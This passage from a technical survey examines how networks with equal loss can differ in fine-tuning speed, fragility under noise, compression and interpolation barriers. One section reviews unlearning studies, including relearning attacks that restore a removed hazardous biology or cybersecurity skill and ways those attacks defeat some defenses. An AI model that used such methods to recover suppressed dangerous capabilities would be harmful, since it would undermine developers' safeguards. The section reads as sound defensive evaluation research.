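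They then fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. The best balance between scores on a mathematics test and a broad knowledge test came at about 60% pretraining text, close to the prediction. The mathematics score was highest when the learning rate was above the critical value for pretraining text, and the knowledge score was best preserved when it was below. This is encouraging evidence that measuring curvature before fine-tuning can predict the side effects, though it comes from one model and one kind of fine-tuning data. The experiment does not test the harder task of predicting which of two models with equal loss will forget more.

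## Loss curves when both networks get the same further training

Curvature only predicts how a network will respond to fine-tuning. A more direct test is to fine-tune both networks in the same way and compare their loss curves, which plot loss against training steps. If the networks start with equal losses and one learns the new data faster under identical training, the cause must be a difference that existed before that training. The test requires no theory about what that difference is, but its result applies only to the chosen data and training recipe. Two networks may learn one task at the same pace and another at very different speeds.

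### Making the training identical

A fair comparison goes roughly as follows:

1. Save both networks and measure each one's loss on the new task and on older tasks that fine-tuning might damage.
2. Fine-tune both on the same examples in the same order, with the same batch size, learning rates and number of steps.
3. Start the optimizer in the same state for both.
4. At the same steps for both, measure the losses on held-out data, which neither network trains on.
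5. Restore the saved weights and repeat with several random seeds and a range of learning rates.

Each seed fixes the order of the training examples for both networks. Subtracting one network's loss from the other's within each seed removes much of the variation caused by that order. The remaining gap is convincing if it is large compared with how much it varies from seed to seed.

Differences in optimizer state are easy to overlook. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and squared gradients, and these averages set the size of the weight's next step. A checkpoint from partway through training may include its averages, while a published model often doesn't. If one network starts with saved averages and the other starts without them, the two get different training. The simplest remedy is to discard any saved averages before training either network further.

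The choice of optimizer also affects how large a difference appears. In one step of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.005, the lopsided two-weight network's output rose 50 times as much as the balanced network's. AdamW's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. At the same learning rate, that step would raise the balanced network's output to 1.01 and the lopsided network's to 1.05, so the lopsided network's output would rise only about 5 times as much.

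Comparing the networks at a single learning rate can be even more misleading. At a rate of 0.005, gradient descent brings the lopsided network's loss on the new target below 0.01 in 3 steps, while the balanced network needs about 130. But this difference disappears when each network trains at its own best rate. Both then reach the target in a single step, the balanced network at a rate of about 0.41 and the lopsided one at about 0.01.

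If the developer has already chosen a training recipe, comparing the networks at a fixed learning rate shows what will happen under that recipe. To estimate how quickly someone else could teach the network a new skill, it is better to compare the networks at their own best learning rates, because that person can try several.

Measuring performance on older tasks matters because two networks can learn the new data equally well but lose different amounts of what they knew. In the experiments by Watts and colleagues, the rise in pretraining loss differed about fivefold between models that had reached the same loss on code.

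### Reducing a curve to a number

People usually summarize a loss curve by the number of steps to reach some threshold, the loss at a fixed step, or the area under the curve. Dividing the area by the number of steps gives the average loss. When two curves cross, either network can look better on each measure, depending on where the researcher sets the threshold or stops the run.

Suppose two networks both start at a loss of 4. Network A's loss falls quickly but levels off at 2, following 2 + 2e^(−t/20) after t steps. Network B's loss falls more slowly but approaches 1.5, following 1.5 + 2.5e^(−t/100). The curves cross at about step 161.

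| Summary | Network A | Network B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to a loss of 3 | 14 | 51 | A |
| Steps to a loss of 1.9 | never | 183 | B |
| Loss at step 50 | 2.16 | 3.02 | A |
| Loss at step 500 | 2.00 | 1.52 | B |
| Average loss over 200 steps | 2.20 | 2.58 | A |
| Average loss over 500 steps | 2.08 | 2.00 | B |

Each summary also has its own weakness. The number of steps to a threshold depends on where the curve starts, so a network with a slightly lower initial loss may get there first even if it learns no faster. The loss at a fixed step is a single measurement, which may be noisy. The area under the curve averages out the noise, but a long flat stretch at the end can obscure the early difference. Accuracy does not change until the correct answer scores higher than every other answer, and the loss may have been falling long before that.

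It is therefore best to publish the whole loss curve and to choose how to summarize it before running the test, based on the intended use. The early steps are relevant to someone worried about a quick, low-compute attack on a released model, while the end of the curve matters more to a developer who plans a long fine-tuning run.

### The oracle-matching experiment

Research on unlearning gives the clearest evidence that models with matching outputs can still learn differently. Unlearning tries to remove a skill from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Most methods fine-tune the model until its outputs no longer show the skill. Ideally, its outputs would match those of an oracle, a model that never saw the unwanted material. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether matching the oracle's outputs would remove the skill.

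They did this in two settings, language and arithmetic. The language networks had about 100 million weights. The reference model trained on 1 billion tokens of English web text and 1 billion tokens of Korean, while the oracle trained only on the English. The arithmetic networks had about 300 million weights, and both trained on a mixture of ordinary English text and synthetic equations and word problems. The reference model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction. The reference model correctly answered about 87% of addition and subtraction problems and about the same share of multiplication and division problems.

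Lee and colleagues then made two copies of the oracle in each setting by distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. One copy, the experienced student, started from the reference model's weights and so already had the unwanted skill, while the other, the fresh student, started from random weights. Lee and colleagues trained both to minimize the KL divergence from the oracle on the full mixture of data, including the Korean text or the multiplication and division problems, and the divergence fell close to zero for both.

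In the relearning test, the oracle and both students were fine-tuned on the removed skill for 500 steps. The language setting used about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the Korean text the reference model had seen. The arithmetic setting used about 2 million tokens, with multiplication and division problems mixed with English text at a ratio of 1:3.

Lee and colleagues measured performance every five steps and repeated the test at ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. They also plotted a best-rate curve, which shows the best result among the ten rates at each step.

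| Network | Starting weights | Training before the test | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | Data without the removed skill | Slow |
| Experienced student | Reference model, which had the skill | Copying the oracle | Much faster |
| Fresh student | Random | Copying the oracle | About as slow as the oracle |

The order was the same in both settings, at every learning rate and on the best-rate curve. The attack was strong, since even the oracle reached about 50% on multiplication and division. The paper presents the curves only as plots, so it shows a clear ranking but doesn't state a speed ratio.

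In the two-weight example, the gap vanished once each network trained at its best learning rate. A gap caused only by a difference in the scale of the weights should shrink in the same way on the best-rate curve. The experienced student's lead was consistent across learning rates and did not disappear on that curve, so it probably reflects more than scale.

### Why the fresh student is the decisive control

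The experienced student's advantage must come from the weights it started with, because the fresh student went through the same copying on the same data and still relearned slowly. Comparing the experienced student only with the oracle would leave two other explanations open. Copying a teacher might make any network easier to train afterwards, or the students might have benefited from processing Korean text while copying, which the oracle had never done.

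The lead author's later essay, *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, explains the result by saying that the original weights already encoded the skill, copying the oracle disconnected it from the outputs, and fine-tuning only had to reconnect it. This is plausible, but the relearning test does not examine the network's internals, so it cannot show what survived. The lead author also suspects that no low-compute method can robustly remove a skill after training, a much broader claim than the experiment supports.

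The control also doesn't equalize total training. The experienced student had more, on English as well as Korean, and longer pretraining can itself change how a language model responds to fine-tuning. A stricter control would start from weights trained equally long on English and a third language. The oracle had trained on about half as much text as the fresh student processed, yet the two learned Korean at about the same pace, which is some evidence that the amount of training matters little here.

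Partial erasure provides further evidence that the inherited weights matter. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the skill with a standard unlearning method, then damaged the weights θ by replacing them with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β was 0.1 and α ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. They trained the damaged network to copy the undamaged one until it recovered 95% of its performance on the skills to be kept, or until it had gone once through the pretraining data. The larger α was, the more slowly the network relearned the suppressed skill. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute spent. In arithmetic, meaningful improvement began only at an α of about 0.55. More damage also required more retraining, so the two effects are hard to separate completely.

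### What imperfect matching and small scale leave open

The experienced student can have a head start in its outputs even when its divergence from the oracle is close to zero. Suppose the oracle gives the correct Korean token a probability of one in a million, and the experienced student gives it one in ten thousand. If the two networks otherwise agree, the divergence is only about 0.00009, but the student starts with a loss of 9.2 on that token and the oracle starts with 13.8. Comparing the experienced student with the fresh student does not exclude this explanation, because the fresh student never had a preference for the correct Korean tokens that it could retain.

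Measuring the loss on held-out Korean before the first relearning step would reveal a head start of this kind, because the loss depends on the probability of the correct token, however small. Training the students to match the oracle's logits would limit such differences.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that small traces of an unlearned skill in a model's outputs can matter. They applied three standard unlearning methods and distilled each resulting model into a fresh student. The students relearned more slowly than the models they had copied. The weakest result came from an arithmetic teacher that still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for a better teacher. The weaker teacher also scored lower on addition and subtraction (62% against 80%). Lee and colleagues suggest that the benefit of distillation depends on how cleanly the teacher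 separates the unlearned skills from the retained ones.

The networks were also small and not very capable. Before unlearning, the language reference model had a loss of 4.94 on English text, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 140 tokens at every position. Korean made up half of its training data, whereas a dangerous skill in a commercial model might depend on a tiny share. English and Korean are easier to separate than, say, ordinary biology and the knowledge needed to make a weapon. The paper describes repeated seeds for several later experiments but none for oracle matching.

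Lee and colleagues tested partial erasure on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The erasure slowed relearning for both subjects. But at the damage level they used, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 0.55 to 0.49, so the models being compared no longer behaved alike. They attribute the drop to limited retraining, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

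The Gemma experiments also show why testing with one fine-tuning recipe is not enough. The team varied the data, the length of the texts and whether the attacker slightly shrank the weights before training. One defense, which adds noise to the model's representations of harmful material, held up better against some attacks but was much weaker when the attacker shrank the weights first, so a researcher who omitted that attack would have overestimated the defense.

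The number of relearning steps can also change whether an unlearning method appears to have worked. In the smaller language and arithmetic models, several methods looked successful before relearning but deteriorated quickly once it began. Methods designed to resist relearning also lost much of their effect under stronger attacks. One of them used sharpness-aware minimization, which flattens the loss around the trained weights, but this was evidently not enough to keep the skill from returning.

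### Predicting the response from short training episodes

Testing every possible kind of fine-tuning is impractical. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) instead gave each checkpoint four short, standard training episodes and used the resulting measurements, which they call L-STATE, to predict how it would respond to other training.

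Their starting point is a theorem about checkpoints with equal scores. Suppose two checkpoints have identical benchmark scores, and let r and r′ be the changes in those scores that some further training would cause. A predictor that sees only the current scores must make the same forecast, y, for both. The triangle inequality gives the proof in one line:

‖r − r′‖ ≤ ‖r − y‖ + ‖y − r′‖.

At least one of the two errors must therefore be at least half the distance between r and r′. In the two-weight example, one gradient step raises the two networks' outputs by 0.01 and 0.50, so any forecast based on their current outputs alone must be wrong by at least 0.245 for one of them. The theorem also implies that current scores can predict the response perfectly only if all checkpoints with the same scores respond identically. It does not establish how often checkpoints with equal scores respond differently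 in practice.

Liu and colleagues measured responses in five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each from a different family. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. For each model they ran three sequences of eight short synthetic tasks and saved nine checkpoints per sequence, including the starting point. This produced 27 checkpoints per model and 135 in total.

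The standard episodes trained each checkpoint on four other synthetic tasks: converting data from one layout to another, chaining two rules, rewriting symbols and summarizing tables. Each episode started from a fresh copy of the checkpoint with a reset optimizer and ran for eight AdamW steps on 32 examples. The team measured the loss before and after each episode on the same held-out examples of mathematics, code, science, reading and general text. L-STATE consists of 25 numbers: the five starting losses and the 20 changes in loss, five for each of the four episodes.

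Liu and colleagues tried to predict how the five scores would change after eight steps of training on mathematics, code, science or reading questions. They compared two ways of using the 20 changes to do this. The direct method fits a linear formula to them. The operator method predicts the response as a weighted sum of the checkpoint's own four episode responses, with weights learned from other model families.

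They developed the methods on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, fitting them on two families and testing them on the third. Both methods reduced the mean squared error by 39.4% compared with a formula that used only the current scores. For GLM-4-9B, they fixed all their predictions before running the training. There the direct method reduced the error by 71.8% and the operator method by 78.3%. In a second test of this kind, on Granite-3.1-8B, the direct method reduced it by 78.4% and the operator method by 70.7%.

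These percentages overstate how informative the episodes are, because the formula based on current scores was a poor baseline. During development, predicting the average response of the other families gave a squared error about 37.5% lower than the formula's, without using any measurement of the new checkpoint. The direct method improved on that average by only about 3%. The Mistral family accounted for roughly three quarters of the formula's squared error, so the pooled result depends heavily on it.

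The later tests included a more demanding baseline, which averaged the responses of earlier families at the same point in the training sequence. The direct method's squared error was about 43% lower than this baseline's on GLM and 38% lower on Granite, which is better evidence that the episodes carry useful information about a new family.

It is less clear how much the loss curves reveal about individual checkpoints. Liu and colleagues shuffled the episode results among the checkpoints within each family used for fitting, then refitted a formula based on all 25 numbers. The correctly matched results beat the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones for Qwen and Mistral, but not for OLMo. The margin for Qwen was small: the correctly matched results reduced error by 90.1%, compared with 87.3% at the 95th percentile. Much of the predictive power may therefore come from differences between families,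 and less from differences between checkpoints of the same model.

### The failure on science training

When GLM was trained on science questions, the operator method predicted the wrong direction for every score change large enough to have a clear direction. The direct method, which used the same measurements, got all of these directions right, as did the formula based on current scores.

Liu and colleagues repeated the science training four more times from each of the 27 GLM checkpoints. The science score always changed in the same direction across runs from the same checkpoint, so random variation in training could not explain the failure. The failure more likely came from the weights that the operator method had learned from other families. Fits that left out different families gave weights pointing in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as −0.555.

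Here too, the choice of error measure affects which method looks better. The operator method had a lower average error on this task than the formula based on current scores (0.82 against 0.97), even though it got the directions wrong, predicting harm where training helped or the reverse.

For code, science and reading, a later analysis of all five families rejected the assumption that they share the same weights. The result for mathematics was inconclusive. A formula that works for several model families may therefore give the wrong sign for another.

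### Added information without matched pairs

The 135 checkpoints were generally not matched in their current scores. The study shows that short training episodes can provide information that those scores don't, but it does not compare networks that behave alike to see which will learn faster. It is therefore weaker evidence of hidden differences than the oracle-matching experiment, although its models are far larger.

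The data may contain a few suitable comparisons. Each training sequence began with a new adapter that did not affect the output, so the three starting checkpoints in each family computed the same function. With the usual LoRA initialization, the adapters would still contain different random weights, which, like idle neurons, affect learning but not the output. Liu and colleagues do not report how differently these checkpoints responded to training.

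The probe saves little computation when the training of interest is as short as one of its episodes. Its four episodes take 32 optimizer steps, the same as four direct runs of that training, so it saves steps only when it replaces more than four runs. The savings could be much greater for long fine-tuning runs, but the study tested nothing longer than 16 steps, and responses did not scale simply with the number of steps.

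*TuneAhead* (2026), by Luo and colleagues, provides independent evidence on longer training. It predicts a model's final score from features of the fine-tuning dataset and a short probe run. The study covers more than 1,300 checkpoints fine-tuned from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding the probe run to the dataset features reduced the prediction error from 3.90 to 2.17. The main evaluation used a broad knowledge test, but the method also predicted scores well on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

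*TuneAhead* is meant to help decide which fine-tuning runs should get their full compute budget. A stricter cutoff saves more compute but also rejects more runs that would have succeeded. The results support the idea that the early part of a training run helps predict how it ends. But all the runs started from the same model, so the results show how to choose between datasets. Predicting which of two models that behave the same will learn a dataset faster would require varying the model while keeping the data fixed.

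## Weight noise, compression and interpolation

Every fine-tuning comparison depends on the chosen dataset and training recipe. Researchers can also change the weights without training and measure how the loss changes. Adding noise moves the weights in random directions. Compression sets some of them to zero or restricts them to a few values. Interpolation moves one network's weights toward another's. In their basic form, all three require only forward passes, so repeating them at many strengths is practical.

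### Adding noise to the weights

A noise sweep works as follows:

1. Measure the loss of the unmodified network on a fixed set of data.
2. Add to each weight an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero.
3. Measure the loss on the same data, then restore the weights.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and average the results.
5. Raise the standard deviation of the noise and start again.

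Plotting the average loss against noise strength gives one curve per network. Averaging over draws matters because a single draw may move the weights mostly along flat directions, which would make a fragile network look robust.

For weak noise with standard deviation σ, the quadratic approximation predicts an average rise in loss of ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. The two-weight networks show where this prediction begins to fail. Without the ReLU, their expected loss under noise is exactly

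½[(a² + b²)σ² + σ⁴].

The first term is the quadratic prediction. The second comes from the product of the noise in the two weights, which the curvature at the starting point does not include. At σ = 0.1 the second term is negligible, and the expected loss is 0.01 for the balanced network and 0.50 for the lopsided one. At σ = 1 the balanced network's expected loss is 1.5, while the quadratic prediction is 1.0.

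### Scaling the noise to each layer

Adding noise of the same size to every weight is a poor choice when layers differ in scale. If a typical weight is 0.02 in one layer and 1 in another, noise of 0.02 is as large as the weights in the first layer but only 2% of the size of those in the second. A sweep over noise sizes then mostly measures how well the network tolerates damage to the layers with the smallest weights.

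In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights at random initialization. They multiplied this size by a single factor, γ, to set the overall strength. The initial size does not depend on how long training lasts, so every model they compared received the same amount of noise.

If the noise is instead scaled to the trained weights, at 1% of each weight, the output of both two-weight networks shifts by about 1.4% and the difference between them disappears. Noise scaled to the initial weights would still reveal the difference, provided that both networks started at the same scale. Scaling to the trained weights is therefore better for finding differences that do not come from weight size, while a sweep with a common fixed scale shows which network will degrade more under a change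 of a given absolute size.

### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

Springer and colleagues asked whether more pretraining always gives a better model after fine-tuning. Their main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open language model with about 1 billion weights and published checkpoints. They took checkpoints from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one on a dataset of instructions and responses, choosing the best of seven learning rates for each checkpoint.

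Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its results fell to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

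The checkpoints behaved differently even before fine-tuning. The later one scored better, and its final learning rate was lower because the developer reduced the rate throughout the run. The experiment therefore can't show that two models with equal scores respond differently, but it does show that the checkpoint with the better score before fine-tuning was the worse one to fine-tune.

The effect also depended on the model and the task. When the team taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining did not harm the new skill but did reduce some older ones. They found no overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion weights at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. OLMo-1B had seen roughly 2,500 tokens per weight when its decline began. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, a 7-billion-weight model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that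 point, but the experiments do not test this.

The noise sweeps used much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights. Springer and colleagues trained them from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, so the final learning rates did not differ. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on web text like that used in pretraining. At any given noise strength, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. The same rise in loss produces a smaller rise in perplexity when a model starts with a lower loss, so measuring perplexity understates this trend, if anything.

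With more pretraining, the perplexity after adding noise first fell, because the model improved faster than it became fragile, and then rose as the fragility outweighed the improvement. With stronger noise, the rise began after fewer training tokens. A longer-trained model's loss may therefore increase more under noise and still end up lower, so comparing models by the increase in loss can favor a different model than comparing them by the loss after noise.

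A simplified theory in the paper explains how this can happen. It uses a network of two layers without ReLUs, each a d × d matrix, which learns the features of its task one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the loss. It also requires new nonzero weights in both layers, and noise in either layer is multiplied by the weights in the other. With noise of variance γ² per weight, this adds 2dγ²s to the expected loss. The net change is

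(2dγ² − s)s,

so learning the feature makes the noisy network worse whenever s is below 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, the threshold is 2. The network benefits from every feature stronger than that, and every weaker one costs more under noise than it contributes.

As with noise, fine-tuning the small models at a fixed learning rate raised perplexity on web text more when the models had been pretrained on more tokens. Springer and colleagues found that the distance the weights moved depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the length of pretraining. The longer-trained models thus deteriorated more because they were more sensitive to a weight change of similar size. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six tasks they plotted, and performance on the new task itself for two.

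### Damage beyond the quadratic prediction

Rising curvature accounts for only part of the growing fragility. Springer and colleagues took three of the small models, trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, and moved the weights of each along one random direction. The measured loss followed the quadratic curve from the Hessian close to the trained weights, but was substantially higher than the curve further away. The same happened when they moved the weights toward those of a copy fine-tuned to classify news articles.

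Watts and colleagues found the opposite error, with quadratic predictions that were usually too high. Both groups fine-tuned small language models, but on different data. The approximation can evidently err in either direction, so a curvature measurement does not give a safe upper limit on the damage from a large change. A sweep that reaches the size of the planned change avoids this problem because it measures the loss there directly.

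### Learning-rate decay as a possible cause

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) proposed that the fragility comes more from lowering the learning rate during pretraining than from the number of tokens alone. As the learning rate η falls, the stability limit of 2/η rises, so the model can settle into sharper regions.

To test the idea on large models, they needed an estimate of sharpness that took little compute. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the weights, without scaling it to each layer, and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the noise. They averaged over about 4,000 samples of text and ten draws of noise for each batch. A replication would need to hold the weights in 32-bit precision, because bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart and rounding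 would erase most of the noise.

The paper compares the estimate with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on checkpoints of Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million weights. The two curves followed each other closely through pretraining. The paper shows this agreement in a plot but gives no correlation coefficient. The largest model in the main study has over 500 times as many weights as Pythia-14m.

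The estimate may also fail to track sharpness because random noise samples all directions. For weak noise, the expected divergence therefore depends on the sum of the curvatures, not on the largest one. A network with one direction of curvature 100 and a network with 1,000 directions of curvature 0.1 would get the same estimate, though their sharpness differs a thousandfold. The Pythia check supports using the estimate to follow one model through training, but it gives much weaker support for using it to compare two different models.

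Estimated sharpness rose during pretraining in all five models that Rofin and colleagues examined. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, were trained mostly at a constant learning rate, with a short decay at the end. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant stage and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting followed the same pattern in SmolLM3. When fine-tuned at a high learning rate, checkpoints from the decay stage lost much more of their general skills than earlier ones.

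A direct experiment failed to reproduce the effect. Rofin and colleagues resumed SmolLM3's pretraining from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed similar curves in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect that 2,000 steps were too few or that the different training data affected the result, and they say their evidence does not establish causation.

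The small models of Springer and colleagues also complicate the explanation. All of them finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive to noise. Longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to rise, and this could reconcile the two studies. Separating the effect of training length from that of decay length would require runs with the same number of decay steps after constant-learning-rate stages of different lengths.

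Rofin and colleagues also varied the fine-tuning learning rate. In four models with about 1 billion weights each, copies fine-tuned at a higher rate had lost more of their general ability by the time they reached the same loss on the instruction data. Copies of one model can therefore match on fine-tuning loss and still differ in how well they have kept older skills, so it is worth testing those skills even when two models come from the same original.

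### Pruning and quantization sweeps

Pruning sets some weights to zero. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights first. A sweep removes a larger share at each step and records the loss. Retraining usually follows pruning in practice, but it is best left out here, because a network that learns quickly may also recover quickly, and the sweep would then mix two kinds of latent difference.

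Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step. With b bits per weight and a grid centered on zero, the usual step is the largest absolute weight in the layer divided by 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1. A sweep measures the loss at progressively fewer bits.

Rounding weights to a fine grid with spacing s acts much like adding noise. The errors spread roughly evenly between −s/2 and s/2, so their standard deviation is about 0.29s. The table gives this standard deviation for several bit widths, along with the rise in loss that the quadratic approximation predicts.

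| Bits per weight | Step, as a share of the largest weight | Equivalent noise | Predicted rise in loss, relative to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.032 | 0.009 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 330 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 16,000 |

The fast growth in the last column helps explain why networks seem to collapse suddenly. A rise of 0.0005 at 8 bits is too small to notice, but it would become about 0.16 at 4 bits and 0.9 at 3 bits. The comparison with noise becomes unreliable at 2 or 3 bits, where many weights round to zero and the errors are no longer spread evenly.

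The point of collapse should be defined before the sweep, for example as the coarsest grid at which the loss stays within 0.1 of its original value. Testing only whole numbers of bits limits precision, since two networks that both work at 4 bits and fail at 3 may still differ considerably in how much rounding they tolerate. Varying the step s continuously measures that tolerance more precisely.

The loss does not always rise smoothly as the grid gets coarser, because some weights happen to lie on grid points. The output of the two-weight network (0.8, 1.25), which fell to 0.94 with a step of 0.25, falls only to 0.96 with the coarser step of 0.4. In a large network these effects mostly average out. Random rounding moves each weight up or down with a probability that depends on its distance from the two nearest grid points. In a small network, repeating the sweep with random rounding gives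 a steadier curve.

### What a per-layer scale hides

Setting the step from the largest weight in each layer makes quantization insensitive to that layer's scale. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by 10 also multiplies the step by 10, so every weight rounds to the same grid position. If the next layer's weights are divided by 10, as in the lopsided network, the quantized network's outputs don't change. Each layer of the lopsided network has only one weight, which sets the step, so rounding doesn't change it. On the fixed grid used earlier, the smaller weight rounded to zero.

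Using one quantization scale per layer does not compensate for rescaling individual neurons within that layer. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5), so that it computes relu(x). Rounding to 4 bits leaves all four weights unchanged. Rescaling only the second neuron can give incoming weights (1, 0.04) and outgoing weights (0.5, 12.5) without changing the function. But the rounding step is then 0.14 in the first layer, which rounds 0.04 to zero, and 1.79 in the second, which rounds 0.5 to zero. Each neuron loses one of its two weights, so the network outputs zero for every input.

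Pruning involves the same choice. Suppose a network has incoming weights (1, 0.3) and outgoing weights (1, 0.3), so its output for input 1 is 1.09. Removing the smaller half of all its weights leaves an output of 1. Dividing the incoming weights by 10 and multiplying the outgoing ones by 10 doesn't change the function, but the two smallest weights are now both in the first layer, and removing them reduces the output to zero. Removing the smaller half of the weights within each layer gives an output of 1 in both cases.

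A sweep meant to predict how two models will behave after release should use the compression method that the developer will apply. Also running the sweep on a fixed grid helps locate the cause of any difference. If two networks differ on the fixed grid but match with a per-layer scale, the difference probably lies in the relative scale of their layers.

### Compression of models with similar scores

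The mid-training experiment by Watts and colleagues comes close to a comparison of matched models. Their flatter version of OLMo-2-1B scored almost the same as the standard one before compression but lost much less under 4-bit quantization. This suggests that models with similar scores can differ greatly in robustness. However, the experiment compared only one pair of models at one bit width, and it doesn't show how much compression would make either model collapse.

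The timing of learning-rate decay may matter for compression as well as fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, which found that quantization error increases when developers lower the learning rate. Checkpoints from just before and just after the decay could be a revealing pair for a sweep, but they would first need to be matched on loss, which the decay usually improves. Springer and colleagues left pruning to later work.

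Theory suggests that compression is linked to the local learning coefficient, which is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed excess loss is halved. For a bowl-shaped minimum, this is half a bit per weight. A network with a lower coefficient should therefore need fewer extra bits as the allowed excess loss shrinks.

The coefficient alone can't predict the point at which quantization makes a network collapse. It describes how fast the required precision grows, not how much precision is needed at a given tolerance. The balanced and lopsided networks have the same coefficient but respond very differently to rounding. Ordinary quantization also rounds each weight to a nearby grid point without searching the whole region for the best setting.

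### Loss barriers and the order of neurons

Interpolation mixes the weights of two networks with the same architecture. For weights θ₁ and θ₂, the straight line between them consists of the points αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the corresponding mixture of the endpoint losses:

max over α of { L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)] }.

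In practice, researchers measure the loss at evenly spaced points and take the largest excess. The balanced and lopsided networks have a barrier of 2.05 although they compute exactly the same function, so a barrier alone is not evidence that two networks behave differently.

Reordering neurons can also create a barrier. Suppose a network computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x. Its incoming and outgoing weights are both (1, −1). Swapping the two neurons changes both to (−1, 1) without changing the function. At the midpoint between the two versions, every weight is zero, so the output is always zero.

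Independently trained networks have no reason to put corresponding neurons in the same position. Before interpolating, researchers therefore align the neurons:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record each neuron's activations.
2. In each layer, compare every neuron of the first network with every neuron of the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity.
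4. Reorder the second network's neurons to match, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, which leaves its function unchanged.
5. Where the architecture allows it, rescale the matched neurons so that their weights have similar sizes.

A simple check is to shuffle a network's neurons and align the shuffled copy with the original, which should remove the barrier completely. For two different networks, the best pairing of neurons may be hard to find, so the barrier that remains after alignment is only an upper limit on the barrier under the best pairing.

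The path also has to be straight for the test to be very informative. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) connected independently trained networks by curved paths of low loss, first for models that generate images and then for models that match images with captions. They repeatedly moved groups of layers part of the way toward the other network, training the result until its loss was low again after each move. They note that straight paths without a loss barrier typically require either a shared early stage of training or a reordering of the neurons. Since low-loss curves can connect such different-looking solutions, finding one is weak evidence that two networks are alike.

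### Text classifiers in separate basins

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gave barriers a different interpretation. It examined copies of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned in the same way to classify text. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

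The classifiers performed similarly on ordinary test data but very differently on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", though both contain the same words. A classifier that relies on shared words will get such pairs wrong.

Juneja and colleagues interpolated among the five classifiers that did best on these pairs and the five that did worst. Lines within either group had little or no barrier on the ordinary test data, while lines between the groups tended to have a large one. They then grouped a larger set of classifiers into basins, based on the largest barrier on any part of the line between any two classifiers. Basin membership predicted the HANS results much better than sharpness did. They also found distinct basins for a second task, recognizing duplicate questions.

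The neurons were probably aligned already, because every classifier started from the same pretrained weights. Juneja and colleagues ran an alignment method on the neurons within each attention head (a component that combines information from different words), and it kept the original order, but the researchers caution that a better order might exist. The classifiers were less closely matched than their similar accuracy suggests, since performance on ordinary test data differed significantly between the basins. The barrier revealed a difference in strategy that the standard score obscured, though a sensitive enough comparison of ordinary test results might also have shown some sign of it.

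### Do barriers imply different mechanisms?

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this kind of result into the conjecture that two trained networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss line connects them, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons. The paper defines two networks as mechanistically similar if changing the same attributes of the input, such as the background of an image, doesn't affect the performance of either.

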